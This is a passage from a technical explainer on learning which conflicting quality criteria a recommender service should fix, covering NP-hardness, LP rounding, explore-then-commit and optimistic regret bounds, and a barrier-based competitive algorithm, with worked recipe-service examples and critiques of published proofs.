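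Interactions between pairs of criteria can change which state is best. Suppose satisfying diversity and revenue together fills the page with unfamiliar sponsored recipes, which adds 1 to both of their complaint losses. The last row of the table then has losses of 2, 4 and 2, so its g rises from 6 to 8, and fixing relevance alone becomes the best choice. Interactions can also lower losses. Awasthi and colleagues mention that false positive rates are related to accuracy, so fixing one should reduce complaints about the other.

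The assumption that a set adds the same amount to every member simplifies the model but isn't crucial, since separate amounts would multiply the number of unknowns by at most m. The small size of the sets is much more important. If complaints about relevance depended arbitrarily on all twenty criteria at once, that single set would have over a million configurations.

### Finding the best state

Good estimates of these numbers give an estimate of g for every state, but the system still has to find the state where g is smallest. Awasthi and colleagues assume an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes the estimates and returns the best valid state. Their running times, which exclude the oracle's, are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of criteria and the other quantities involved.

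Finding s* is NP-hard even if every criterion is a correlation set of its own. Any graph can be turned into a case of this problem by treating its vertices as criteria and its edges as conflicts, and giving each criterion a loss of 1 when unfixed and 0 when fixed. Then g(s) is k minus the number of fixed criteria, so s* is a largest independent set of the graph, and finding one is a classic NP-hard problem. A polynomial-time method for finding s* would therefore give polynomial-time methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

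Awasthi and colleagues also write that computing s* generally requires time exponential in k. NP-hardness does not imply this, and such claims usually relied on a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the conjecture, and published the proof with a version in the proof-checking language Lean (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Such a disproof does not provide a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems, so the oracle remains a real assumption.

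Checking every state is practical when there are few criteria, because a computer can calculate g for a million states in seconds once it has the estimates. For a recommender with hundreds of metrics, this is impossible, and designers may need an approximation.

Awasthi and colleagues give one for criteria that are independent, in the sense that each forms its own correlation set. Let w_i be the amount by which fixing criterion i lowers its own complaint loss, and let F be the total loss if every criterion could be fixed at once. Suppose that every w_i is positive, since a criterion that fixing does not improve can stay unfixed. Let y_i be 1 if criterion i stays unfixed and 0 otherwise. The best state then solves this problem:

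minimise w_1·y_1 + … + w_k·y_k, with y_i + y_j ≥ 1 for every edge between i and j.

The condition requires the unfixed vertices to include at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover. Since g(s) is F plus the weighted sum, minimising the sum also minimises g.

The problem is hard because each y_i must be 0 or 1. If each y_i can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The method solves this easier version, then fixes every criterion with y_i below 1/2 and leaves the rest unfixed. The result is always a valid state, because two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2.

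The loss is at most twice the optimum. Let W be the smallest weighted sum in the linear program. Each criterion that stays unfixed adds w_i to the loss, and since its y_i is at least 1/2, this is at most 2·w_i·y_i. The resulting state s′ therefore has

g(s′) ≤ F + 2W ≤ 2(F + W) ≤ 2g(s*).

The last step holds because s* also satisfies the conditions of the linear program, so its weighted sum cannot be smaller than W.

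In the recipe example, w is (2, 3, 2) and F is 3. The linear program gives y = (0, 1, 0), which leaves relevance unfixed and fixes the other two, so the method finds s*. The method does worse when three criteria all conflict with one another and each has a loss of 1 when unfixed and 0 when fixed. The linear program then sets every y_i to 1/2, and rounding leaves all three unfixed for a loss of 3, although fixing any one of them would give a loss of 2. A simple improvement is to go through the criteria after rounding and fix any that has no fixed neighbour, which solves this example.

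The proof in the 2020 paper mistakenly adds the fixing cost c_i to the loss of a fixed criterion, which counts that cost again every day, although g leaves fixing costs out. With this mistake, each fixed criterion in the recipe example would count as 3 instead of 1, w would be (0, 1, 0), and the method would fix only relevance, giving a g of 7. The proof is correct if w_i is defined as above.

The bound F + 2W is well below twice the optimum when fixed criteria still draw many complaints. In the recipe example it is 9, or 1.5 times the optimum of 6. But in general, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant factor below 2 unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. This follows from the unique games conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes, roughly, as saying that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once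 can be extremely hard even to approximate. The conjecture was open for a long time, but Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, including a computer-checked version.

Correlation sets of two make approximation even harder. Their losses can represent a problem in which some pairs of criteria should be in the same condition and others in opposite conditions, with a penalty for each pair that violates its requirement. The conjecture implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total penalty within any constant factor of the minimum. Awasthi and colleagues also replace the oracle with a rounded linear program in their simulations with pairs, but their factor-of-two theorem does not cover pairs.

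An approximate oracle also weakens a learning algorithm's guarantees. Suppose each state's estimate of g is off by at most ε, and the oracle returns a state whose estimated loss is at most twice the smallest estimate. The true loss of that state is then at most 2g(s*) + 3ε. More data reduces ε but doesn't reduce the factor of two. If the oracle keeps returning a state with twice the optimal loss, the regret grows by g(s*) in every step, even with perfect estimates, so vanishing regret against s* requires an exact oracle. With the rounding method, a system can guarantee only that its average loss will approach at most twice the optimum.

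## Learning the best state by visiting a few states first

The oracle needs an estimate of the loss in every state. The first algorithm that Awasthi and colleagues propose visits only a small collection of states, called a cover, and calculates the losses of all other states from what it observes there. It works as follows:

1. Move to each state of the cover in turn, stay there for N steps, and record the average complaint loss of every criterion.
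2. Give the averages to the oracle, which returns the state with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Move to that state and stay there until the end.

These methods are called explore-then-commit. The algorithm calls the oracle once and ignores all later complaints. With r states in the cover, it changes state about r times, however long the service runs.

### Pairs of states that differ in one criterion

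Suppose that each correlation set has at most two members, and call two criteria partners if they form a set. The loss of criterion i then depends only on whether i is fixed and which of its partners are fixed. Each partner j contributes an amount that depends only on i and j.

To isolate the effect of j, the algorithm compares two states that agree on everything except j. Let j be unfixed in s and fixed in s′, and let criterion i be in the same condition b in both (b = 1 if fixed, 0 if unfixed). The difference

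X_b(i, j) = μ_i^{s′} − μ_i^s

is the change in the expected complaints about i when the system also satisfies j. All other contributions to the loss of i cancel, so every such pair of states gives the same difference.

A cover contains such a pair for every two partners i and j and each b that the conflict graph allows, which excludes b = 1 when i and j conflict. For a criterion in a set by itself, the cover contains two states that differ only in that criterion.

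The main texts of the 2020 paper and the 2024 version both omit the condition that the two states agree on all other criteria. Without this condition, the difference could mix the effects of several partners. The 2020 appendix includes the condition, but defines X_b(i, j) with the opposite sign from the one its proof uses. A programmer who followed that definition would subtract effects that should be added.

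Four states are enough to cover a correlation set of two criteria, i and j: one with neither fixed, one with only i fixed, one with only j fixed, and one with both fixed. All other criteria stay unfixed in these states. A set with one criterion needs two states, so a cover for n correlation sets needs at most 4n states.

The number of states to visit is usually far below the bound, because the sets share states. The state with nothing fixed is used for every set, and the state with only i fixed is used for every set that contains i. With k criteria and p compatible pairs, the total is 1 + k + p. For 20 criteria, with 20 single sets and 30 compatible pairs, the total is 51, compared with a bound of 200. Even if all 190 pairs are compatible, visiting 211 states is enough to estimate the losses of more than a million states.

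### Calculating the loss of an unvisited state

To estimate the loss of criterion i in an unvisited state s, start from any state u in the cover in which i is in the same condition b as in s. Then correct for each partner whose condition differs:

μ_i^s = μ_i^u + (the sum of X_b(i, j) over partners j fixed in s but not in u) − (the sum of X_b(i, j) over partners j fixed in u but not in s).

The formula is exact when the means are exact, because changing one partner changes only one term in the loss of i.

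Suppose the recipe service adds a fourth criterion, speed, which conflicts with none of the others. Speed's average loss is 3 when unfixed and 1 when fixed. As before, fixing both diversity and revenue adds 1 to the loss of each. Fixing both revenue and speed adds 0.5 to the loss of each, perhaps because users who expect a fast page are more annoyed by slow advertisements. The service has ten valid states, and the cover contains 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 of them. The last three rows are calculated from the first seven.

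| Fixed criteria | Diversity loss | Relevance loss | Revenue loss | Speed loss | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Diversity | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Relevance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Revenue | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Diversity and revenue | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Revenue and speed | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Relevance and speed (not visited) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
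| Diversity and speed (not visited) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Diversity, revenue and speed (not visited) | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

The revenue loss in the last row illustrates the formula. With only revenue fixed, the loss is 1. Fixing diversity as well raises it to 2, an effect of 1, and fixing speed instead raises it to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. With all three fixed, the loss is therefore 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

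The service has never tried the best state, relevance with speed. A team that kept the best state it had visited would lose 10 a day instead of 8.

### How long to stay in each state

In practice the averages contain random errors, and longer stays reduce them. But longer stays also keep the service in poor states for longer.

Exploration takes rN steps. Each of the k criteria loses at most B per step, so exploration adds at most about kB · rN to the regret. The average of N observations is typically off by an amount of order B/√N. Over k criteria, the estimate of g is then off by up to about kB/√N, and the oracle may choose a state that is worse than the best one by about that much. The service keeps this state for up to T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

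kB · (rN + T/√N).

The two terms are equal when N = (T/r)^(2/3), and each is then r^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For a million steps and a cover of eight states, N is 2,500 and the total is 20,000 + 20,000 = 40,000. Staying 625 steps in each state gives 5,000 + 40,000 = 45,000, and staying 10,000 steps gives 80,000 + 10,000 = 90,000.

The full bound that Awasthi and colleagues state is, up to a constant factor,

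k · r^(1/3) · (c + B) · (log rkT)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where k is the number of criteria, r the number of states in the cover, c the largest fixing cost, B the largest complaint loss of one criterion in one step, and T the number of steps. The logarithm is there because all rk averages must be accurate at once. The proof sets the margin of error wide enough that the probability of any average falling outside it is negligible. The moves between states add at most about rk²(c + B), which does not grow with T.

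If the service runs a thousand times longer, the average regret per step falls only to about a tenth.

The algorithm's constants also affect whether there is enough time to explore. It sets N to 10 · T^(2/3) · (log rkT)^(1/3) / r^(2/3). For a million steps, 20 criteria and 51 states, N is about 20,000, so exploration would take 1.02 million steps, more than the million available. Exploration fits within T steps only if T exceeds about 1,000 · r · log(rkT), which is 1.06 million here. Without the factor of 10, which does not affect the rate, exploration would take about 102,000 steps. This is about 280 years if a step is a day, or ten weeks if the service counts complaints every minute.

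N depends on T, so the designers also need to know in advance how long the service will run. If they do not, they can plan for a short period and restart with a period twice as long each time one ends, which multiplies the bound only by a constant.

This rate is a property of the algorithm rather than of the problem, because it comes from fixing the length of exploration beforehand. The algorithm explores for the same number of steps even if one state is clearly best after a week, and it cannot correct a wrong choice afterwards. In bandits with switching costs, by contrast, the T^(2/3) regret comes from the need to switch often.

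### Errors that add up

The proof of this bound has a gap. It shows that, with high probability, every average measured in the cover is within some ε of its true value. It then assumes that the estimated loss of each criterion is also within ε in every other state, so that the estimate of g is off by at most kε. But the loss of a criterion in an unvisited state is calculated from several averages, and their errors can add up to more than ε.

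In the last row of the table, the revenue loss is 1 + (2 − 1) + (1.5 − 1) = 2 + 1.5 − 1. If the first two averages are too high by ε and the third is too low by ε, the result is too high by 3ε. With the cover described above, the estimate for a criterion with d ≥ 1 fixed partners can be off by (2d − 1)ε. With other covers, the error can reach (2d + 1)ε. If each of 20 criteria has three partners, the estimate of g can be off by 100ε when everything is fixed, instead of the 20ε in the proof. If all pairs are partners, it can be off by 740ε.

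Random errors often cancel, but the proof cannot assume that they do. The oracle picks the lowest of what may be exponentially many estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be the lowest if all its errors are negative.

The gap changes how the bound depends on the number of criteria, but not how it depends on T. If errors can be D times as large as the proof assumes, the sum to balance becomes rN + D · T/√N. The best N and the bound then both grow by a factor of D^(2/3). This factor is about 3 if each criterion has three partners (D = 5) and about 11 if all 20 criteria are partners of one another (D = 37). In the worst case, with r treated separately, the factor k in the bound becomes k^(5/3). The 2024 version states the same formula for unvisited states and the same bound, with no factor for the number of partners.

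### Larger correlation sets

When three or more criteria form a correlation set, the effect of one partner may depend on another, so measuring partners one at a time is no longer enough. Awasthi and colleagues therefore divide each criterion's partners into groups so that partners in different groups never share a set. If the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 6, 7}, the partners of criterion 1 form the groups {2, 3, 4} and {6, 7}. For every two configurations of a group, the cover must contain a pair of states that have those configurations and are otherwise identical. The loss in an unvisited state is again the loss in a visited state plus one measured difference per group.

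The regret bound keeps its form, but the cover may need up to n · 2^(mn) states, where m is the size of the largest set. For ten sets of three, that is more than ten billion. The cover cannot exceed the number of valid states, but if it contains all of them, it doesn't reduce the number of states to visit. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the cover could be exponentially large in the worst case, but expected it to be rather small in practice.

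Much of this growth comes from the grouping rule. With 20 compatible criteria, for example, every pair could be a correlation set. For each criterion, the other 19 then all share sets with one another, so they form a single group with 2^19 configurations. The general cover therefore contains all 1,048,576 states, although the method for pairs solves the same problem with 211 states.

A far smaller selection of states is enough, though Awasthi and colleagues do not make this argument. Each state's loss is a sum of numbers from a set of at most n · 2^m unknowns so, as in any linear system, the losses of at most that many well-chosen states determine all the others. One such choice, which extends the cover for pairs, is to visit every valid configuration of the members of each correlation set, with all other criteria unfixed. Fixing one criterion shows its separate effect, fixing two shows what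 the combination adds to the separate effects, and fixing three shows what remains after the separate and pairwise effects. The loss of any other state is the loss with nothing fixed plus all the effects that apply to that state.

For ten sets of three, this requires visiting at most 80 states. Errors still add up, and each set containing a criterion can contribute up to 3^m times the error of a single average, or 27 times for sets of three. For fixed sets, this factor does not depend on T. *Beyond Binary* (Cortes et al.) builds on the same linear structure to extend the model to continuous settings.

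Even fewer than 1 + k + p states can be enough, because the algorithm observes the loss of each criterion separately and can run many comparisons at once. In the simplest case, with no partners and no conflicts, it needs only two states, one with everything unfixed and one with everything fixed. The 2020 paper uses k + 1 states.

Pairs allow similar savings. Suppose 20 compatible criteria form five groups of four, and every two criteria in the same group are partners. This gives 30 pairs, so the cover above has 51 states, but eight are enough. Each of the eight states uses a different combination of fixed and unfixed for the first three criteria, the same in every group, and fixes the fourth criterion when an odd number of those three are fixed.

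Each criterion is unfixed in four of the states. In one of these, its three partners are also unfixed, and in each of the other three, a different pair of partners is fixed. If the partners' effects are x, y and z, these states give x + y, x + z and y + z, which determine all three effects. In the four states where the criterion is fixed, either exactly one partner is fixed or all three are, which is also enough to determine the effects.

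The regret bound depends on r only through its cube root, so going from 51 states to eight lowers the bound by a factor of less than two. But with N set as the algorithm specifies, the shortest period long enough for exploration falls from 1.06 million steps to about 135,000.

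## Learning while choosing: optimistic estimates and the simulations

Unlike explore-then-commit, Awasthi and colleagues' second algorithm learns from every step and keeps revising its choices. The basic version, for independent criteria, has regret that grows with √T instead of T^(2/3). If a service runs a thousand times longer, its average regret per step falls to about 1/32 of its earlier value, compared with a tenth under explore-then-commit.

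When criteria are independent, 2k averages describe all the complaints: the average loss of each criterion when fixed and when unfixed. Let n be the number of steps that a criterion has spent in one of these conditions. The algorithm's estimate for that condition is

observed average − 10B · √(log(kT/δ) / n),

where δ is a small probability of failure, which the proof sets to 1/T⁴. The estimate is called optimistic because it is almost certainly below the true loss. The subtracted margin shrinks as n grows. The algorithm works as follows:

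1. Spend one step in the state with nothing fixed and one in each state with a single fixed criterion. This gives at least one observation of every criterion in both conditions.
2. Give the optimistic estimates to the oracle, which returns the valid state with the lowest estimated total.
3. Move to that state. Look up how long each criterion has already spent in the condition it has there, and stay for the shortest of these times. Then go back to step 2.

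Each round of steps 2 and 3 is an episode, and by its end at least one of the 2k counts has doubled. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses the same rule for general Markov decision processes, but counts visits to every combination of state and action. With twenty compatible criteria, that means 22 million counts, compared with 40 when counting by criterion and condition. The paper's regret bound is 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)) for S states and A actions, where D is the average number of steps between the two states that are hardest to reach from each other. In the same example, S is 1,048,576, A is 21 and D is 20, so this bound falls below T only after about 5 · 10²⁰ steps.

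### Eight episodes in the recipe service

In the three-criterion recipe service, the average losses are 3 for diversity, 4 for relevance and 3 for revenue when unfixed, and 1 for each when fixed. Fixing diversity and revenue gives the lowest daily loss, 6, and fixing relevance alone gives the next lowest, 7.

Suppose the first observations are misleading. On the one day in step 1 when diversity is fixed, the loss from complaints about it is 2.5 instead of its average of 1, and the same happens with revenue. All other losses equal their averages. To keep the numbers small, this example uses a margin of 2/√n and leaves out days spent passing through other states.

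After the first four days, each criterion has been unfixed for three days and fixed for one. The optimistic estimate for fixing relevance is

(3 − 1.15) + (1 − 2) + (3 − 1.15) ≈ 2.69,

and the estimate for fixing diversity and revenue is

(2.5 − 2) + (4 − 1.15) + (2.5 − 2) ≈ 3.85.

All other states have higher estimates, so the algorithm fixes relevance. It stays for one day, because relevance has only been fixed for one day before. The later episodes follow in the same way:

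| Episode | Estimate with relevance fixed | Estimate with diversity and revenue fixed | Choice | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 3.85 | Relevance | 1 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 3.85 | Relevance | 2 |
| 3 | 4.37 | 3.85 | Diversity and revenue | 1 |
| 4 | 4.37 | 3.67 | Diversity and revenue | 2 |
| 5 | 4.37 | 3.93 | Diversity and revenue | 4 |
| 6 | 4.37 | 4.33 | Diversity and revenue | 8 |
| 7 | 4.37 | 4.72 | Relevance | 4 |
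| 8 | 5.03 | 4.72 | Diversity and revenue | 16 |

A team that used plain averages would compare 7 for relevance with 2.5 + 4 + 2.5 = 9 for the alternative, so it would keep relevance fixed permanently and lose an extra 1 a day. The algorithm leaves relevance after three days, because the estimate for that state rises as its margins shrink, while the estimate for the alternative still has wide margins. In episode 7 the algorithm returns to relevance for four days, because it now has comparatively little data on that state. It spends 31 of the 38 days in the table in the best state.

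Some of the estimates in this example are negative, such as 1 − 2 for relevance in the first episode. Since real losses are never negative, designers can replace negative estimates with zero, and the estimates remain optimistic. In this example, the first change would then happen one episode earlier. If the oracle is the rounded linear program, the replacement also prevents negative estimated losses for fixed criteria, which would invalidate the program's factor-of-two guarantee.

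### Why optimism keeps the regret low

There are few episodes because counts cannot double often. After step 1 each of the 2k counts is at least 1, and none can exceed T, so each can double at most log₂ T times. This means there are at most 2k · log₂ T episodes, or 797 for 20 criteria and a million steps. Many may not require a change of state, like episodes 4 to 6 above.

To bound the loss within an episode, suppose that every observed average is within its margin of the true one. Let g̃(s) be the sum of the optimistic estimates in state s. The oracle chose s because g̃(s) ≤ g̃(s*), and optimism means that g̃(s*) ≤ g(s*). Therefore

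g(s) − g(s*) ≤ g(s) − g̃(s) ≤ the sum over all criteria of 20B · √(log(kT/δ) / n).

The last expression is twice the sum of the margins in s. A state much worse than s* can be chosen only while at least one of its margins is still wide, and staying in that state narrows them.

We still have to add this up over all episodes. For one criterion in one condition, we divide the length of each stay by the square root of the total length of the earlier stays. If no stay is longer than all the earlier ones together, these ratios sum to at most (1 + √2) times the square root of the total time. Jaksch and colleagues prove this inequality, and step 3 ensures that its condition holds, because a stay is never longer than the smallest count.

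Awasthi and colleagues do not add up all the episodes directly. They call an episode good if its state is at most ε worse than s* per step, and bad otherwise. Good episodes add at most εT to the regret. For bad episodes, the inequalities above limit both the number of steps and the regret, which is at most about 400k²B² · log(kT/δ)/ε. Setting ε = 1/√T leads to the published bound, which is of order

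k² · (c + B)² · √T · log T.

The 2024 version states the same bound.

If the designers counted losses in cents instead of dollars, the regret would be 100 times as large but the bound would be 10,000 times as large, because the choice of ε ignores the size of the losses. The sum of the two parts is smallest at ε = 20kB · √(log(kT/δ)/T), where it is 40kB · √(T · log(kT/δ)).

The split also creates a gap in the proof. The 2020 paper states the inequality about stays without its condition and applies it to the bad episodes alone, where the condition can fail. For example, after 1,000 good steps, the first bad episode can last 1,000 steps even though no bad steps came before it. Jaksch and colleagues, who use a similar split, close this gap by showing that late bad episodes add no more than they would if they replaced earlier good ones.

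### A tighter bound

Adding up all episodes without a split avoids both problems. Neither version of the paper does this, but it takes only two more steps. By the inequality about stays, the regret during the stays is at most

20(1 + √2) · B · √(log(kT/δ)) · (the sum of √n over all 2k counts).

The two counts of a criterion add up to at most T, so their square roots add up to at most √(2T). The k criteria together give at most k√(2T), and the regret during the stays is at most about

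68 · kB · √(T · log(kT/δ)).

With δ = 1/T⁴, this is of order kB · √(T · log kT), compared with k²(c + B)² · √T · log T in the published theorem.

With 20 criteria, a million steps and B = 1, no system can lose more than 20 million. The main term of the bound in the published proof is about 11.5 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The direct sum gives about 11.6 million. Most of that comes from the factor of 10 in the margin, which keeps the margin above B, the largest possible loss per criterion per step, until a criterion has spent about 7,200 steps in a condition.

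A much smaller margin is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how much averages differ from their means, a margin of B · √(log(kT)/n) holds for all counts at all times with probability at least 1 − 4/(kT). This lowers the bound to about 6.8 · kB · √(T · log kT), or 560,000 in the example (0.56 per step), plus at most 4B in case a margin fails.

The loss while moving between states also needs a recount. Awasthi and colleagues put it at order k²(c + B) · log T. But a change of state can take k steps, since each action fixes one criterion. Every one of these steps can cost c for the fix and B for the complaints about each of the k criteria, which is c + kB in total. With at most 2k · log₂ T changes, the moves can therefore cost up to

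2k² · (c + kB) · log₂ T.

In the example with c = 10, this is about 478,000 instead of 175,000. The published order is correct if one action can fix several criteria at once, because a change then takes one step and costs at most k(c + B). The 2024 version mentions such actions when it describes the model, but its formal list of actions omits them.

The complete bound is thus of order

kB · √(T · log kT) + k²(c + kB) · log T.

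The fixing cost c appears only in the second term. After a million steps, that term is nearly as large as the first. Between a million and 100 million steps, it grows by only a third, while the first term grows about elevenfold. A high fixing cost therefore matters mostly early on, whereas the published bound multiplies (c + B)² by √T, so the effect of c keeps growing.

In general, no algorithm can improve the first term by more than the logarithmic factor. Without conflicts, the k criteria are separate two-armed bandit problems, each with an unavoidable regret of order B√T. Cortes and colleagues (2026) use the same argument for continuous settings. Their upper bound for an optimistic algorithm with two unknown numbers per criterion also has a main term of order k√T, up to logarithms.

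Splitting episodes into good and bad gives a bound on the regret during the stays that grows only logarithmically with T, provided every other state is worse than s* by at least some gap Δ. If ε is slightly below Δ, good episodes add no regret, and the regret during the stays is of order k²B² · log(kT)/Δ. Jaksch and colleagues derive a similar bound for their own algorithm. In the recipe service Δ is 1, but among a million states the best two may be almost equal, and the √T bound is then better.

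### Criteria that affect one another

Awasthi and colleagues extend the algorithm to correlation sets with up to m members, provided that each criterion belongs to at most about log k sets. Instead of two averages per criterion, the algorithm keeps one for every joint configuration of the criterion and all its partners. If a criterion belongs to log₂ k sets, it has up to (m − 1) · log₂ k partners, and thus up to 2k^(m−1) configurations. The published regret bound is of order

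m · k^(2m+2) · (c + B)² · √T · log T,

so it grows with k⁶ for pairs and k⁸ for sets of three. The limit of "about log k" sets hides a large difference. With 2 · log₂ k sets per criterion, the number of configurations rises to 2k^(2m−2).

They highlight the special case in which each criterion conflicts with at most a constant number of others, and only conflicting criteria affect each other's complaints. The bound is then of order k⁶(c + B)² · √T · log T. For 20 criteria, k⁶ is 64 million. Even if c + B and all hidden constants were 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss until the service had run for about 10¹⁶ steps.

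Direct summation again gives a much smaller result, which is also absent from both versions. If each criterion has at most P configurations, the square roots of its counts add up to at most √(PT). The regret during the stays is then of order

kB · √(P · T · log(kPT)).

In the special case with at most d conflicts per criterion, a fixed criterion has only one configuration, because all its partners must be unfixed, and an unfixed criterion has at most 2^d configurations. For d = 3, P is therefore 9, and the regret grows in proportion to k (apart from the logarithm) instead of k⁶. Under the general condition with log₂ k sets per criterion, the same calculation gives k^((m+1)/2), or k^1.5 for pairs.

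P still grows exponentially with the number of partners, because the algorithm treats every configuration as unrelated to the others. A criterion with ten compatible partners has 2,048 configurations. But if it forms a pair with each partner, its loss depends on only 22 numbers, which are a starting value and ten partner effects for each of its two conditions. Explore-then-commit and the 2026 algorithms for continuous settings use this additive structure.

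### The 2020 simulations

The 2020 paper compares the two approaches on artificial data. Its conflict graphs have k = 50 or 100 criteria, and each possible edge is present with probability 2 · log(k)/k. Each criterion therefore conflicts with about eight others on average in the smaller graphs and nine in the larger ones. Fixing costs are random numbers between 1 and 5.

Each criterion forms its own correlation set, and the researchers add αk random pairs for varying α. Each criterion then belongs to 2α pairs on average, not α as they write, because each pair has two members. The losses follow exponential distributions, in which larger values are less likely. For a single criterion, the mean loss when unfixed is a multiple of the mean loss when fixed. For a pair, the mean loss is lower when both members are fixed than when only one is.

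With no pairs, the optimistic algorithm has a much lower total loss than explore-then-commit on graphs of various sizes. Its loss is also lower with few pairs, but higher with many. This is consistent with the number of averages each algorithm has to learn. With 100 criteria and α = 5, there are 500 pairs, so each criterion has ten partners on average. The optimistic algorithm may then need to learn about 200,000 separate averages, while explore-then-commit can use a cover of at most 601 states.

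The choice between the two algorithms therefore depends first on how many criteria influence each other's complaints. The optimistic algorithm is better for a service with few such links. It also needs less planning, because the length of the run affects only the logarithm in its margin, whereas explore-then-commit needs that length to set how long it explores.

The theorems require losses between 0 and B, but the simulations use exponential losses, which have no upper limit. The largest of a million draws is typically about 14 times the mean. This mismatch is probably minor, because such large values are rare and similar guarantees exist for exponential losses with adjusted margins. But the paper does not provide such a guarantee, and a B large enough to cover nearly all the draws would make the margins much wider.

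The optimum in the simulations is also only approximate, because the rounded linear program replaces the oracle. The two algorithms can still be compared by their total losses, but this comparison does not show how close either came to the true s*. That would be easy to check, at least for independent criteria, because standard optimisation software can usually find the exact optimum of a graph with 100 vertices.

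The simulated complaints also follow the model exactly. Their averages never change, and the algorithms know all the conflicts and correlation sets in advance. The results help in choosing between the two algorithms, but they are not evidence that real complaints behave this way. In 2024 Awasthi and colleagues also tested the optimistic algorithm with classifiers trained on census data, though the complaints were still simulated.

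## Complaints in any order: the competitive-ratio algorithm of 2020

Both learning algorithms rely on averages that never change. If complaints about relevance stop for a year and then return, an average over the whole period describes neither phase. The 2020 paper by Awasthi and colleagues also gives an algorithm that requires no assumptions about when complaints arrive. Its guarantee is a competitive ratio instead of vanishing regret.

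### The adversarial model

The conflict graph and the fixing costs c_i stay the same. An adversary writes down the whole sequence of complaints before the service starts. Let ℓ_i(t) be the loss from complaints about criterion i in step t. The service incurs this loss only if criterion i is unfixed at the time, and a fixed criterion incurs none. The total loss over T steps is

the sum of ℓ_i(t) over all steps t and all criteria i unfixed at t, plus c_i for every time the service fixes criterion i.

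Unfixing has zero cost. Every ℓ_i(t) lies between 0 and B, and every fixing cost is at least 1. Without these limits, no algorithm could have a finite ratio. The definition of the ratio allows no additive constant, so an algorithm that fixes anything before the first complaint has an infinite ratio on the sequence with no complaints. An algorithm with a finite ratio must therefore wait, and a single complaint can then add a loss of B when fixing beforehand would have cost c_i.

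The model is simpler than the stochastic one in two ways. It has no correlation sets, so the loss from a complaint depends only on whether its own criterion is fixed. Fixed criteria also draw no complaints, whereas in the recipe service they still lost 1 a day. The second simplification matters little for the ratio, because an unavoidable loss adds the same amount to the algorithm's loss and the optimum's. But in practice the service would have to estimate the avoidable part of each complaint's loss and count only that.

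The analysis treats complaints one at a time, so if several criteria draw complaints in the same step, the algorithm goes through them in an arbitrary order. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this cannot raise the optimum's loss, since every choice available before is still available. But the service may have to fix several criteria within one step.

### One ski-rental rule per criterion

Without conflicts, each criterion is a separate ski-rental problem. The service waits until the total cost of complaints about criterion i reaches the fixing cost c_i, then fixes the criterion permanently. If each complaint costs 1 and the fixing costs are whole numbers, the total cost is at most twice the optimum, however many criteria there are.

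Awasthi and colleagues show that this rule can fail badly when criteria conflict. Their example has two conflicting criteria, one that costs 1 to fix and one that costs a larger amount, C. Each round has C complaints about the second criterion and then one about the first, each with a loss of 1.

In every round, the rule waits for C complaints about the expensive criterion, fixes it for C, receives one complaint about the cheap criterion, and fixes that for 1. The second fix undoes the first, so the next round repeats the sequence. Over T rounds the loss is (2C + 2)T. The optimum fixes the expensive criterion at the start and then incurs one complaint per round, for a loss of C + T. With C = 100 and 1,000 rounds, the losses are 202,000 and 1,100, a ratio of about 184. Over more rounds the ratio approaches 2C + 2, so no constant bounds it for all fixing costs.

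In this example, a fix that costs 1 undoes one that cost 100. The rule does not account for this because it depends only on the complaints and cost of the lower-cost criterion.

### Barriers

The solution is to protect each fix in proportion to its cost. Every criterion i has a tally τ_i, which counts the losses from complaints about it, and a barrier κ_i. Both start at 0. The steps below follow the explanation in the paper's text, from which its pseudocode differs in two details discussed further on. When a complaint with loss ℓ arrives about an unfixed criterion i, the algorithm does the following:

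1. Add ℓ to the tally of i.
2. Use ℓ to lower the barriers of i's neighbours, one after another, until the whole amount is used or all these barriers are at 0.
3. If the tally of i is at least c_i and none of its neighbours has a barrier left, fix i. Set its tally to 0 and its barrier to c_i.

In the recipe service, where each fix costs 2, suppose that diversity and revenue are fixed and relevance is not. Fixing relevance would undo both fixes, so complaints about relevance must first reach a total cost of 4, which is 2 for each of the two barriers. If only relevance is fixed, complaints about diversity have to overcome just one barrier.

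In the example with two criteria, the algorithm still loses 2C in the first round, because there are no barriers yet. The expensive criterion then has a barrier of C. The algorithm fixes the cheap criterion only after the next C complaints about it, one per round, have worn that barrier down. Over a full cycle of C rounds, the algorithm loses 3C + 1 and the optimum loses C. For C = 100 and 1,000 rounds, the algorithm's total loss is 3,010 instead of 202,000.

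Unlike the general methods for metrical task systems, the algorithm uses only complaints about criteria that are currently unfixed, which the service receives anyway. It also doesn't need an optimisation oracle, since it handles each complaint by examining only the neighbours of one criterion. This doesn't contradict the fact that finding the best state is NP-hard, because the algorithm is only guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the optimum.

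### Why neighbours share a barrier

A barrier belongs to the fixed criterion, and complaints about any of that criterion's neighbours lower the barrier. Awasthi and colleagues show why this matters with a star, a graph in which one central criterion conflicts with all the others (the leaves) and the leaves do not conflict with one another. The recipe service is a small star with relevance at its centre.

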